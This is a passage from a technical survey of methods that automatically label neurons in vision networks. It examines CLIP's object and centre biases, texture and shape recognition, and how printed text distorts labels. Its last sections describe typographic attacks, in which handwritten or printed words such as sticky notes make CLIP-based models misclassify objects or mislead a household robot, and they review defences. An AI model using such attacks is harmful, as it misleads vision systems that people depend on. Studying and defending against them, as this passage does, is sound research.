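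Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For each of 992 words from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they averaged CLIP's similarity scores between the word and the pictures whose captions contain it. Most of the 20 highest-scoring words named animals, things or sports. "Zebras" came first and "zebra" fifth, while the material word "plastic" was near the middle of the list. "Surfing" and "skateboarding" came sixth and seventh. Activity words may therefore have a similar advantage, which would fit the label "snorkeling" for blue-green neurons.

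The average similarity fell by 0.07 between the first word and the hundredth. This drop matters because SoftWPMI multiplies similarities by 10 before it applies the exponential function. An advantage of 0.07 on a picture therefore doubles a word's probability relative to its rival, about the same as the handicap in the constructed example. The ranking is only a rough guide to how two words compare on the same picture, because it scores each word on its own set of pictures.

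Zhao and colleagues also tried to remedy this by training their model to predict the individual words of the caption from the picture, with more weight on rare words, in addition to CLIP's usual task. Words such as "blurry" and "inside" rose into the top 20, but "giraffe" and "puppy" fell into the bottom 20, so a labeller built on this model might have a different bias.

CLIP's picture vectors do contain information about objects' attributes. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple classifiers trained on these vectors identified the attributes with an accuracy of about 0.9 in scenes with two objects and about 0.6 in crowded ones. A method that chooses words by their similarity to the picture may not use this information.

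CLIP sometimes favours the place over the objects in it. In *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021) had CLIP choose between a word for the place and a word for an object likely to be found there. It chose the place 63% of the time. It tended to choose the object when the object filled the foreground and little of the background was visible. It gave "person" 96% and "resort" 3% for a picture with people in the foreground, but gave "resort" 99% for one with snowboarders in the distance. CLIP therefore favours whatever people would say the picture is of, which is sometimes a place. The label "underwater" for a neuron that probably detects blue fits this pattern.

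### Centre bias

CLIP also has trouble with things away from the centre of the picture. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested this with 418 photographs of a household object on, under or beside a table or chair. Objects on the furniture are usually near the centre, and objects under or beside it are further out. The models had to choose between the object, the furniture, both, and an unrelated answer, and "both" was always correct.

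All 17 models did worse when the object was off-centre. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them, two from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. The last two columns show the effect of the remedies described below.

| Model | Centre | Off-centre | Off-centre, red boxes | Off-centre, attention redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller | 62.9 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 49.2 |
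| OpenAI CLIP, larger | 94.2 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 65.7 | 10.5 | 23.3 | 25.2 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 87.6 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 48.9 |

Random guessing would score 25%. The smaller OpenCLIP model scored well below that on the off-centre pictures, so it must have systematically preferred a wrong answer, presumably the furniture alone.

Position probably accounts for only part of these gaps. Chew and colleagues also pasted small pictures of single objects onto textured backgrounds, so they could change an object's position without changing its size. With the smallest objects, the same four models averaged 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% near the edge. Unlike these artificial pictures, the photographs contain a large piece of furniture that competes with the object.

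Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, even found an advantage for the edges. They divided pictures into seven segments, blanked out all but one and moved the remaining segment around. CLIP usually matched the picture to its caption best when the segment was in the first or last position. The central segment carried the most information, though, because photographers tend to put their subject there. Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP does worse on things near the edge mainly when something more prominent is in the middle. The activation maps in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) are consistent with this. When a plane or bus dominated a picture, CLIP barely located the people in it.

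Chew and colleagues trace the loss to pooling, the step that combines information from all parts of a picture into one vector. Many CLIP models are vision transformers that use an extra vector, the class token, to collect information from the picture's patches. In the last layer, the class token drew mostly on the centre, while the vectors for individual patches still contained information about objects further out. Chew and colleagues also broke down the final vector into a weighted sum of word vectors. "Dog" was among the main words when a dog stood in the middle of a table, but not when the dog was at the edge of the picture. This explanation applies to models with a class token. Other designs also show the bias, but its cause in them is unknown.

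The information lost from the final vector may also depend on the captions. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) compared objects that a model's generated caption mentioned with objects that it left out. Classifiers given the class token identified the main object with 100% accuracy if the caption mentioned it and 87% if it didn't. Classifiers given the average of the object's own patches showed a smaller drop, from 99% to 93%.

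Chew and colleagues tried two remedies that don't require retraining. In the first, an object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws red boxes around them. This raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across the 17 models, but lowered it for some of them and often reduced accuracy in the centre.

The second changes how the class token collects information in the last layer. Let a(j) be the weight that it gives to patch j. Some of its weight goes to its own earlier value, and the remedy removes this part and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

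new weight of patch j = a(j) / Σ over all patches k of a(k)

Off-centre accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 points across the four models in the table, and centre accuracy did not fall. But the ratio between any two patches stays the same, so a central patch keeps its advantage over one at the edge. In the artificial pictures, this remedy left the gap between centre and edge almost unchanged, at 3.4 points, and the red boxes widened it to 4.8.

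### Neurons for backgrounds and edges

These findings suggest that white backgrounds have so little influence on CLIP's scores because caption writers rarely mention a plain background and pooling favours an object in the middle. If the top-activating images of a background neuron show similar objects, the labeller will probably name the neuron after those objects. If the objects have nothing in common, no word will fit well and the label will be close to arbitrary. Labels should be more accurate for backgrounds that people recognise as a place, such as a beach or a ski slope, because captions often name them.

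The red boxes would probably worsen this bias for a background neuron, since they draw attention to the objects. Redistributing attention may help a little. A more direct check would be to cover the central object in each top-activating image and run the labeller again. If the neuron stays active but the label changes, the original label described the object.

Neurons that respond to one side or the edge of the frame are also hard to label, because CLIP makes little use of words for location. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) mapped which parts of a picture contributed to CLIP's match with a phrase. Colour words shifted the match towards the right object, but adding a word such as "left" made no difference. Adding "left edge" to the concept set would therefore help little. The labeller may not even receive the edge, because CLIP's standard preparation scales a picture by its shorter side and keeps only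 the central square. A photograph one and a half times as wide as it is high loses a third of its width. If the target network received the whole picture, a neuron could be responding to something in the part that CLIP never received.

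## Textures and abstract shapes in current vision-language models

A generative vision-language model generates its own text, so it can describe a neuron's pictures as "diagonal stripes" even if no concept set contains that phrase. It can also name an object and its pattern in the same sentence, whereas in CLIP-Dissect the two compete for probability. This removes one way that CLIP's object bias produces wrong labels. But the model still has to recognise the pattern and describe it in enough of the pictures for the label to include it.

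### Describe-and-Dissect step by step

Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai and colleagues built from existing models, first adds crops to the set of probe images. In the images that most activate a neuron, it finds the threshold that best separates high from low values in the activation map, then crops the largest regions above that threshold. The crops keep some of the location information that CLIP-Dissect discards.

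The method next ranks pictures and crops together by the neuron's average activation. BLIP, a captioning model, writes a caption for each of the top ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, receives only the captions. It shortens them and proposes five candidate labels of one to five words, following instructions to find something that most of the captions have in common.

To choose between the candidates, the method has an image generator draw ten pictures of each and runs all 50 through the target network. It ranks them by the neuron's activation, squares the ranks of each candidate's five best pictures and averages the squares. The candidate with the lowest average takes place 1 and the one with the highest takes place 5. The final score is

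score = (5 − place) · c

where c is the average CLIP similarity between the neuron's top-activating images and the pictures generated for the candidate. CLIP therefore still influences the choice. The candidate in place 1 has a weight of 4 and the next has a weight of 3, so the runner-up wins if its c is more than a third higher. Suppose most of a stripe neuron's top-activating images show zebras. Generated zebras will resemble them more than generated stripes do, so "zebras" could win even if plain stripes activate the neuron more strongly.

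### What captions keep and lose

The instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo include two worked examples, each with five captions and a human-written label. The label in one example is "multicolored textiles". Four of its captions describe backgrounds: a soft purple one, a brown one with diagonal lines, a beige one with the rough texture of linen, and a beige one described as both rough and soft. The fifth describes a white windmill with a red door.

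These captions keep the colours and usually mention a texture, but they barely describe it. None gives the width or spacing of the lines, and "rough" and "soft" could describe many different surfaces. The windmill caption mentions no texture, so any texture that picture shared with the others is lost. Only one caption mentions lines, and a language model that receives only the captions cannot determine whether the other pictures had lines too.

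The word "multicolored" in the label is a further error. Four of the five captions give a single colour, so the word describes the set of pictures rather than any one of them. An image generator given this label would probably draw cloth in many colours, which may not activate the neuron.

The label in the other example is "red-themed scenes", for captions about a tractor, an ottoman, a dress, a car and a spool of cable. All five captions contain the word "red", which makes them easy to summarise. Captions are more likely to mention colours than patterns, much as CLIP-Dissect was better at naming plain colours than stripes.

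Some of Describe-and-Dissect's labels show the same difference. Bai and colleagues labelled randomly selected neurons of ResNet-50 using CIFAR-100 as the probe images. For an early neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "snorkeling", Describe-and-Dissect gave "blue-themed scenes", which is probably more accurate. But MILAN described the neuron as "blue and red lines" and Network Dissection as "banded", so the Describe-and-Dissect label may have left out a pattern. Another neuron was labelled "dots" by CLIP-Dissect, "dotted" by Network Dissection and "spots of the color white" by MILAN, but "blue-themed designs" by Describe-and-Dissect. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, which may have made the patterns unusually hard to caption.

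Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a method that first turns pictures into text probably cannot detect purely visual properties such as contrast. They also show a neuron in a late layer that seems to respond to lines. The method missed the lines, which were part of natural scenery in the neuron's pictures.

Raters still preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels to those of older methods. For 800 neurons from four layers of ResNet-50, they compared each label with the neuron's ten top-activating images. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 out of 5, CLIP-Dissect 3.67 and MILAN 3.21. In a smaller test, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 3.54 in the earliest of the four layers and between 4.00 and 4.24 in the others. Using generated pictures to choose between candidate labels improved the ratings in every layer except the earliest, perhaps because the candidates there were too similar. In another test,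 which left out neurons the raters found uninterpretable, the earliest layer scored 3.77 and the last 3.78, so such neurons may explain some of the lower ratings in early layers.

The ratings measure how well a label fits the pictures, which is not always how well it fits the neuron. For example, the crops for one neuron in the earliest layer suggested only "blue", while the whole pictures suggested "aquatic". Bai and colleagues present "aquatic" as the improvement, but neurons in that layer respond only to small patches, so "blue" may well have been the better label.

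Newer models did not clearly improve the descriptions. BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, missed simple features that BLIP had described for some neurons in early layers. When GPT-4o, which can take images directly, replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo, it gave similar labels in many cases, but worse labels where BLIP had captioned the images better.

### Clinical tests of vision

These examples don't show whether the models fail to recognise patterns or just don't mention them. Direct questions can help distinguish the two. In late 2024, researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 vision tests containing 1,586 pictures in total. They took 29 of the tests from batteries for assessing patients and the rest from experimental psychology. In some tests the model named an object, and in others it picked the closest match to a picture, compared two pictures or answered a yes-or-no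 question.

The models slightly outperformed healthy adults at recognising objects, including objects drawn as outlines or silhouettes. They did much worse than people at comparing the length or orientation of lines, and at grouping fragments of a contour into a shape. Clinicians would consider a patient impaired on a test if they scored more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude were impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini on 16.

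Naming tasks were more common among the object tests, which may account for part of the difference. But the models named ordinary letters and shapes as well as people did, and became much less accurate when the same letters or shapes overlapped.

The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 across the tests, so replacing one with another as the labeller may not reveal a pattern that the first one missed.

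### Matching shapes and textures

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested models on shapes and textures separately. They showed models a picture with four panels and asked which of three panels contained the same shape, or the same texture, as the fourth. Random guessing would score 33%. To get shapes without obvious names, they automatically cut regions out of photographs by brightness or colour. For comparison, they also used outlines of familiar things such as cats and chairs.

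Familiar outlines were easier for the models than abstract shapes. When the shapes were rotated and filled with different textures, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 77% of the familiar outlines and 58% of the abstract shapes. None of the generative models tested exceeded 79% on the abstract shapes, while people made almost no mistakes on either kind.

For textures, Eppel and colleagues used flat patterns cut from photographs and, in a separate test, realistic materials on three-dimensional objects. In the easy version of the flat-texture test, the texture always filled the same shape on a black background. In the hard version, the shape and the background texture changed from panel to panel. In the materials test, the object, background and lighting changed. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

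| Model | Flat texture, easy | Flat texture, hard | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 88 | 91 |
| Grok-2 | 97 | 82 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 64 | 62 |
| CLIP vectors, compared directly | 94 | 36 | 42 |
| CLIP vectors, after a trained network | 98 | 78 | 54 |
| People | 99 | 98 | 93 |

GPT-4o matched materials almost as well as people did, but it was clearly worse than people at matching flat textures, which people find easier than materials. Eppel and colleagues suggest that the training pictures contain many real materials in real scenes and few abstract patterns. If so, a neuron for wood or metal would be easier to label than one for an unnamed repeating pattern. But Claude was weak on both tasks, so familiarity with materials does not help every model equally.

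The results for CLIP matter for methods such as SemanticLens, which average the CLIP vectors of a neuron's pictures. When only the texture stayed the same, comparing the vectors directly was barely better than guessing. A small network that Eppel and colleagues trained to extract the texture from the same vectors reached 78%. CLIP's vectors therefore contain much of the information about texture, but shape and background affect the similarity between two pictures more. If a neuron's pictures share only a texture, their average vector will probably reflect that texture only weakly.

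One of the shape tests is closer to neuron labelling than the others. A model described the shape in each panel without reference to the other panels, and another model chose the match from the descriptions alone. On the abstract shapes with changing textures, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68% this way, compared with 58% when it worked from the picture. On plain-coloured shapes, it scored 84% from descriptions and 90% from the picture. The models were therefore about as accurate with descriptions alone as with pictures.

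The mistakes show how captions can hide a pattern that several images share. The models often described the same shape differently when it was rotated or its texture changed. Both descriptions could be true, but they had too little in common to reveal that the shape was the same. The same problem arises when a language model summarises captions for any neuron whose pictures show one pattern in several settings.

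### Do the models rely on shape or texture?

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, studied which of the two a model uses to recognise an object. They used 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Answering "cat" counts as a decision by shape and answering "elephant" as a decision by texture. Leaving out all other answers, they defined

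shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Shape bias is 96% in people, 22% in ResNet-50 and about 60% in a large CLIP model. The generative models scored between 53% and 74% when they chose from a list of 16 objects. Models that could both choose from the list and write a short caption averaged 62% with the list and 64% with captions. They named one of the two objects less often in captions (71% of the time, compared with 79% with the list) because some captions were too general to identify anything.

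Each picture contains two valid clues, a shape and a texture, but the models' answers usually reflected only one. Gavrikov and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a small open model, put almost all the probability on a single answer. Its two most likely answers included both the shape and the texture in only 18% of cases. Because the vision encoder passes on information about both, they conclude that the language model suppresses one of them. A captioner that does the same could name an object and leave out its surface texture, even though its vision encoder had encoded both.

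Instructions changed the balance between texture and shape somewhat. Asking for the texture usually had more effect than asking for the shape, which the models tended to use anyway. With prompts optimised by another language model, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. This range is an optimistic estimate of how far prompts can shift the bias, because the search for prompts used the same pictures as the test.

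This test does not show that a prompt favouring texture makes a model name textures. Every correct answer in it is the name of an object, so a model that relies on texture calls elephant skin "elephant". By the same reasoning, it would call a patch of black and white stripes "zebra". A neuron labeller needs an instruction to describe the surface without naming what it belongs to, and Gavrikov and colleagues did not test that.

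### Results from 2026

Current models are much stronger than those in the tests above, but many of their errors are still on elementary visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

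Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. This matters for methods that try to correct a poor caption with a better language model. The language model cannot infer stripes that the caption leaves out, and even a model that receives the picture may gain little from reasoning about it for longer.

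The 73% is a share of errors, so it does not measure how often a model misjudges a picture. It also depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues based each group on a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Their printed examples require a model to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign and to count the mugs without steam. Counting and connecting a colour with a position are different from describing a texture. Frontier models had also made significant progress on the test in the previous six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

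*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores because it excludes questions that models already answered reliably. Three people had independently answered each of the remaining 2,876 questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of them, even with three tries at each question. On questions about colour, it solved 65.4% and Qwen-3.8-Max solved 69.2%, so models can still make mistakes about colour in difficult pictures, even though captions usually keep it. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions that required fine visual distinctions but only 27.5% of those that required counting.

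Perception was also the largest source of errors in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested intuitive visual reasoning with 522 tasks. Perception errors made up 53% of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. Missing a decisive visual cue caused 21% of the errors, and mistaking an object, a person or a person's role caused 20%. Recognising things can therefore be hard for these models, at least in pictures chosen to be difficult.

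### From answering questions to labelling neurons

High scores on perception tests don't guarantee that a model will name the pattern a neuron detects, because test questions specify what to look for, while a model labelling a neuron has to decide what to mention. For example, a model that reliably recognises a striped shirt when asked about it may still caption the picture "a man on a beach".

Suppose all ten of a neuron's captioned pictures contain stripes, and the captioner mentions them with the same probability in each picture, independently of the others. The chance that at least six captions mention stripes is about 5% if that probability is 30%, and about 85% if it is 70%. How often the captioner tends to mention stripes can therefore decide whether they appear in most of the captions, even if it would recognise them every time when asked.

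Low test scores don't directly show how well a model will label neurons either, because few neuron labels depend on counting mugs or tracing a line through a tangle. A labeller also has several pictures of the same pattern, so it can miss the pattern in one and find it in another. This helps most when the model receives all the pictures together and can compare them, and least when it captions each one alone. Adding pictures that don't activate the neuron can make the comparison more informative.

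Weaknesses with unnamed shapes and flat textures matter most for labelling, because neurons in early layers often respond to such things. Eppel and colleagues' pictures would allow a more direct test. A researcher could take ten pictures that share one texture on different shapes and backgrounds, and ask a model what they have in common. A second model could then use the description to pick out new pictures with that texture. If the second model failed even though the first could match the same textures directly from the pictures, the information would have been lost in the wording.

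## Words printed inside the pictures

CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when the apple has the word "iPod" written on it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced MILAN, cites this example from OpenAI research published in 2021. OpenAI calls such cases "typographic attacks". They often work with a photograph of handwriting, so they require only pen and paper.

A neuron labeller can make the same mistake without an attacker. Probe images contain words on shop signs, packaging and book covers, and in watermarks. A labeller that reads these words may use their meaning to describe a neuron, even when the words have no effect on it.

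A model reads a word in a picture when the word moves the picture's vector towards the vector for the word's meaning. OpenAI found single neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

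A printed word can mislead CLIP even when it is not among the possible answers. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, put the word "beetle" on a picture of an apple. "Beetle" was not on their list of classes, and CLIP chose "bee". Removing a word from a concept set may therefore just make the labeller choose a word with a similar meaning.

### Why web captions teach a model to read

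People who post a picture of a poster or book cover often repeat its words in the caption. Training on captions therefore favours printed words for the same reason it favours main objects.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text detector on the pictures in LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in their pictures, or 30% counting near matches to allow for the detector's spelling mistakes.

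These figures may be higher than those for web pictures in general. The makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pictures and captions that matched poorly, and CLIP tends to give high scores to captions that repeat printed words. In CC12M, which was built without CLIP, 37% of the pictures contained text and 6% of the caption words exactly matched printed words.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much CLIP relies on the shared words by erasing them from the pictures and filling the gaps from the surroundings. The average score between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.299. When they instead erased areas shaped like the text in other pictures, it fell only to 0.334, so the damage to the picture explains little of the drop. The gap between the two results is 0.035. In SoftWPMI, a score difference of that size between two words multiplies the probability of one relative to the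 other by about 1.4 on every picture.

To test whether the captions cause models to read printed text, they trained small models on different selections of three million picture-caption pairs. The models trained only on pictures with text became the best at matching words to pictures of those words, but they recognised objects badly. For object recognition, the captions mattered more than the printed text itself. A model trained on pictures that all contained text, but whose captions repeated none of it, classified 19.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, close to the 20.4% of a model trained on a random selection. When every caption word also appeared in the picture, accuracy was 1.2%.

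Lin and colleagues then trained a larger model on 107 million pictures in which the detector had found no text. They tested it on plain pictures of single words. The average similarity between such a picture and its word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B. A labeller built on this model would respond much less to printed words, but the model is also weaker in general. It classified 52.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while OpenAI's CLIP classified 63.3% correctly. The gap may be partly because the model was trained on about a quarter as many pictures.

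Captioners learn to read in the same way. Lin and colleagues trained one version of BLIP, the captioner in Describe-and-Dissect, on three million pictures with text and another on three million without. They then trained both versions further on each captioning task and scored their captions by agreement with human ones. On captions that require reading, the first version scored 92.1 and the second 41.5. The second did better on ordinary photographs, scoring 116.2 against 108.9.

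### How often printed words mislead models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real photographs. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The model has to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. For comparison, Westerhoff and colleagues made copies of the photographs and covered the writing with the colour of the note.

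Writing in the pictures lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-like models by an average of 26 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them and for four generative models.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
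| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the OpenAI model chose the written word more often than the object. The original OpenAI models did much worse than the others at every size. Both LLaVA models use an OpenAI vision encoder that scored only 33.9% on its own, which suggests that a larger language model can make up for much of the encoder's weakness. But size doesn't guarantee a high score, since the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision scored 71.0%.

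Scores also varied with the training data, from 68% to 92% for models with the same architecture. Training on one collection gave 88.7% when it was unfiltered, but 71.2% after its makers kept only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly. A model that selects another model's training data can therefore pass on its tendency to read the words in images.

The weakness still affects systems built on CLIP. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) filled simulated homes with stickers that named the target object. The stickers misled a household robot in 67.8% of the 59 episodes where the researchers could separate this effect from the robot's other failures.

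These percentages don't measure how often neuron labels are wrong. In *SCAM* the model chooses between only two answers, one of which is the written word, while CLIP-Dissect chooses from 20,000. The notes in *SCAM* also never name the object beside them, whereas text in ordinary pictures often does. When a taxi has the word "taxi" on it, reading the word leads to the right answer.

The size of the text also matters. Accuracy in *SCAM* fell as the note took up more of the picture. But Lin and colleagues found web pictures in which even small text dominated CLIP's score, so a small caption or watermark is not necessarily harmless.

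### Where in CLIP the reading happens

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information a network's internal vectors contain, to locate where CLIP models recognize printed words. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture. For every layer of several CLIP models, they trained one probe to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the printed word.

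Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and rose abruptly in the second. By the last layer, the probe identified the word with more than 99% accuracy in every model.

The increase came from the attention layers. Each of these has several attention heads, which collect information from the patches of the picture in parallel. To find the heads that read, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. Let a(j) be the weight that the class token gives to patch j in one head. For one picture,

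share of attention on text = Σ over text patches j of a(j) / Σ over all patches k of a(k)

In the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, had a much larger share than the rest. The head with the largest share also responded to ordinary ImageNet pictures that contained watermarks or copyright notices, so a popular source of probe images contains text that CLIP detects.

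Hufe and colleagues switched off the heads with the largest shares one at a time, for the class token only. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on pictures with wrong words, and stopped before accuracy on normal pictures had fallen by one point. They ended up switching off 8 to 29 heads, or 4.5% to 10.1% of the total. Accuracy on pictures with wrong class names rose by 17 to 22 points. Accuracy on a separate test of reading words fell by 8 to 30 points, as expected if the model uses these heads to read.

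A second experiment varied how the class token's attention in these heads was split between itself and the patches. The more attention went to the patches, the more strongly the printed word determined the answer. The remedy for centre bias that redistributes attention removes the class token's attention to itself in the last layer. If some of the reading heads are in that layer, the remedy could make printed words influence the labeller more.

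Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the heads without labelled pictures. They divided each head's output into sparse features and scored each feature in two ways. The first score is the average CLIP similarity between the pictures that activate the feature, which is low for text features because a book cover and an engraved plaque, for example, have little in common except their lettering. The second is the share of the feature's activation that comes from patches with text. They averaged each score over each head's features and suppressed the heads that stood out.

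The table compares results averaged over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method, trains an extra token to put in front of each class name. The generated text includes neon signs, street signs, billboards and watermarks, which resemble the text in probe images more than sticky notes do.

| Method | Normal pictures | Sticky notes | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
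| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, similarity score | 80.5 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, text score | 81.1 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, similarity score, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

The similarity score gave the best result on sticky notes, but with it the largest model lost about 3 points on normal pictures. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

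In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) hid the text inside the network instead. Vision transformers use a few patches to store information about the whole picture, and these patches lose their own content. By moving this storage onto the patches that contain text, Jiang and colleagues made CLIP 43% more robust to typographic attacks without further training.

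These methods suit labellers that compare words with CLIP's final picture vector. They would help less with many generative models, which also receive the vectors of individual patches. Hufe and colleagues changed only the class token, so the patch vectors still encode the text.

### From sale signs to "discount"

Suppose a neuron responds to flat white signs, whatever is printed on them. The probe images come mostly from shopping streets, so the three top-activating images all show sale signs. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns show what the labeller would return with the words covered.

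| Picture | "sign" | "discount" | "sign", words covered | "discount", words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop window, "SALE" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Board, "50% OFF" | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Clothes rail, "SALE" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.0015 | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.00002 |

When the words are visible, "discount" is favored over "sign" by a factor of 20. Covering the words reverses this, and "sign" is favored by a factor of 900, although the neuron's activations are the same in both cases.

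The correction term in CLIP-Dissect would probably not help. Few neurons have sale signs as their top-activating images, so "discount" has a low average score across the layer, and the correction lowers its score only a little. "Sign" may fit many neurons, so its score may drop more.

More varied probe images would help. Suppose the neuron had a fourth top-activating image, a blank white sign, with a probability of 0.3 for "sign" and 0.001 for "discount". The products would then be 0.00045 and 0.00003, and "sign" would win. In a set of 28 pictures with similar probabilities, five would have to be blank signs for "sign" to win. The wrong label therefore occurs only when the labeller reads printed words and nearly all the signs in the pictures carry similar ones.

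The labeller could also have answered "text". Whether that is better than "discount" or "sign" depends on the neuron:

- If the neuron responds to the sign, the labeller should ignore the words. Both "discount" and "text" are wrong.
- If it responds to lettering of any kind, "text" is right. CLIP-Dissect did give this label to one such neuron in an early layer of ResNet-152.
- If it responds to the meaning of the words, "discount" is right. This is mainly a possibility when the target network has itself learned from captions, as CLIP has.

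Neurons and features of the second kind occur in several models. Liu and colleagues found features in CLIP that are active on product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, and similar ones in the vision encoders of three families of generative models, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. One InternVL feature responds to typewriter keys, keyboard keys, lettering on bottles and stamped metal. A labeller that reads each word separately would find no common meaning in these pictures. Liu and colleagues also ranked CLIP's heads using scrambled letters and got a similar ranking to the one from real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in the smallest model and 0.79 in a larger one. The heads seem to detect the shape of writing, whether or not it makes sense.

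A generative model can give all three kinds of information in one caption, such as "a white sign that says SALE". A second model that summarises the captions then has to select the part that describes the neuron. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and Berend, 2025) shows that ambiguous words also cause confusion in CLIP. It reports hundreds of components with unexpected meanings, some linked to printed text and others to words with several senses.

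### Finding neurons that respond to printed class names

MILAN has passed a test that required it to describe text as text. Its developers built a training set of 10 ImageNet classes with 1,000 pictures each, and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half the pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on this set could learn to read the corner instead of recognising the object. In the test pictures, the corner contained a random, usually wrong class name. The network classified 58.8% of these test pictures correctly, compared with 69.9% of pictures without misleading words.

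MILAN then described 1,024 neurons of the network, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of these 300 neurons separately to measure the effect on accuracy for pictures with correct class names. They then deleted the neurons one after another, without restoring any, starting with the least important. Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points. When the researchers ranked all the neurons and deleted them in the same way, without using the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point.

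The number 13 was chosen by testing the network on the misleading pictures, which a user would not normally have. A rule that used only pictures with correct class names would have stopped at 8 neurons, for a gain of 3.1 points. Even the larger gain recovers less than half of the 11.1 points lost, so the network still relied somewhat on the words. The experiment doesn't show that all 300 descriptions were right, since nobody checked each neuron separately.

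The result depends on MILAN describing the lettering rather than its meaning. One of the neurons responds to the printed words "airline" and "truck", and MILAN described it as "words and letters". A labeller that went by the words' meaning might have labelled the neuron "vehicles". The neuron would then have looked like an ordinary object detector, and the search for "text" would have missed it.

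MILAN probably has an advantage here. Its image encoder is an ImageNet classifier that never learned from captions, so its training did little to teach it what words mean. MILAN was also trained on descriptions by people who saw the active regions of 15 pictures for each neuron, and some of them wrote "text". But MILAN can mention text too readily. For one neuron that a person described as "sign or monument, keyboard", it repeated "text on a sign".

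### Masking the words for the labeller only

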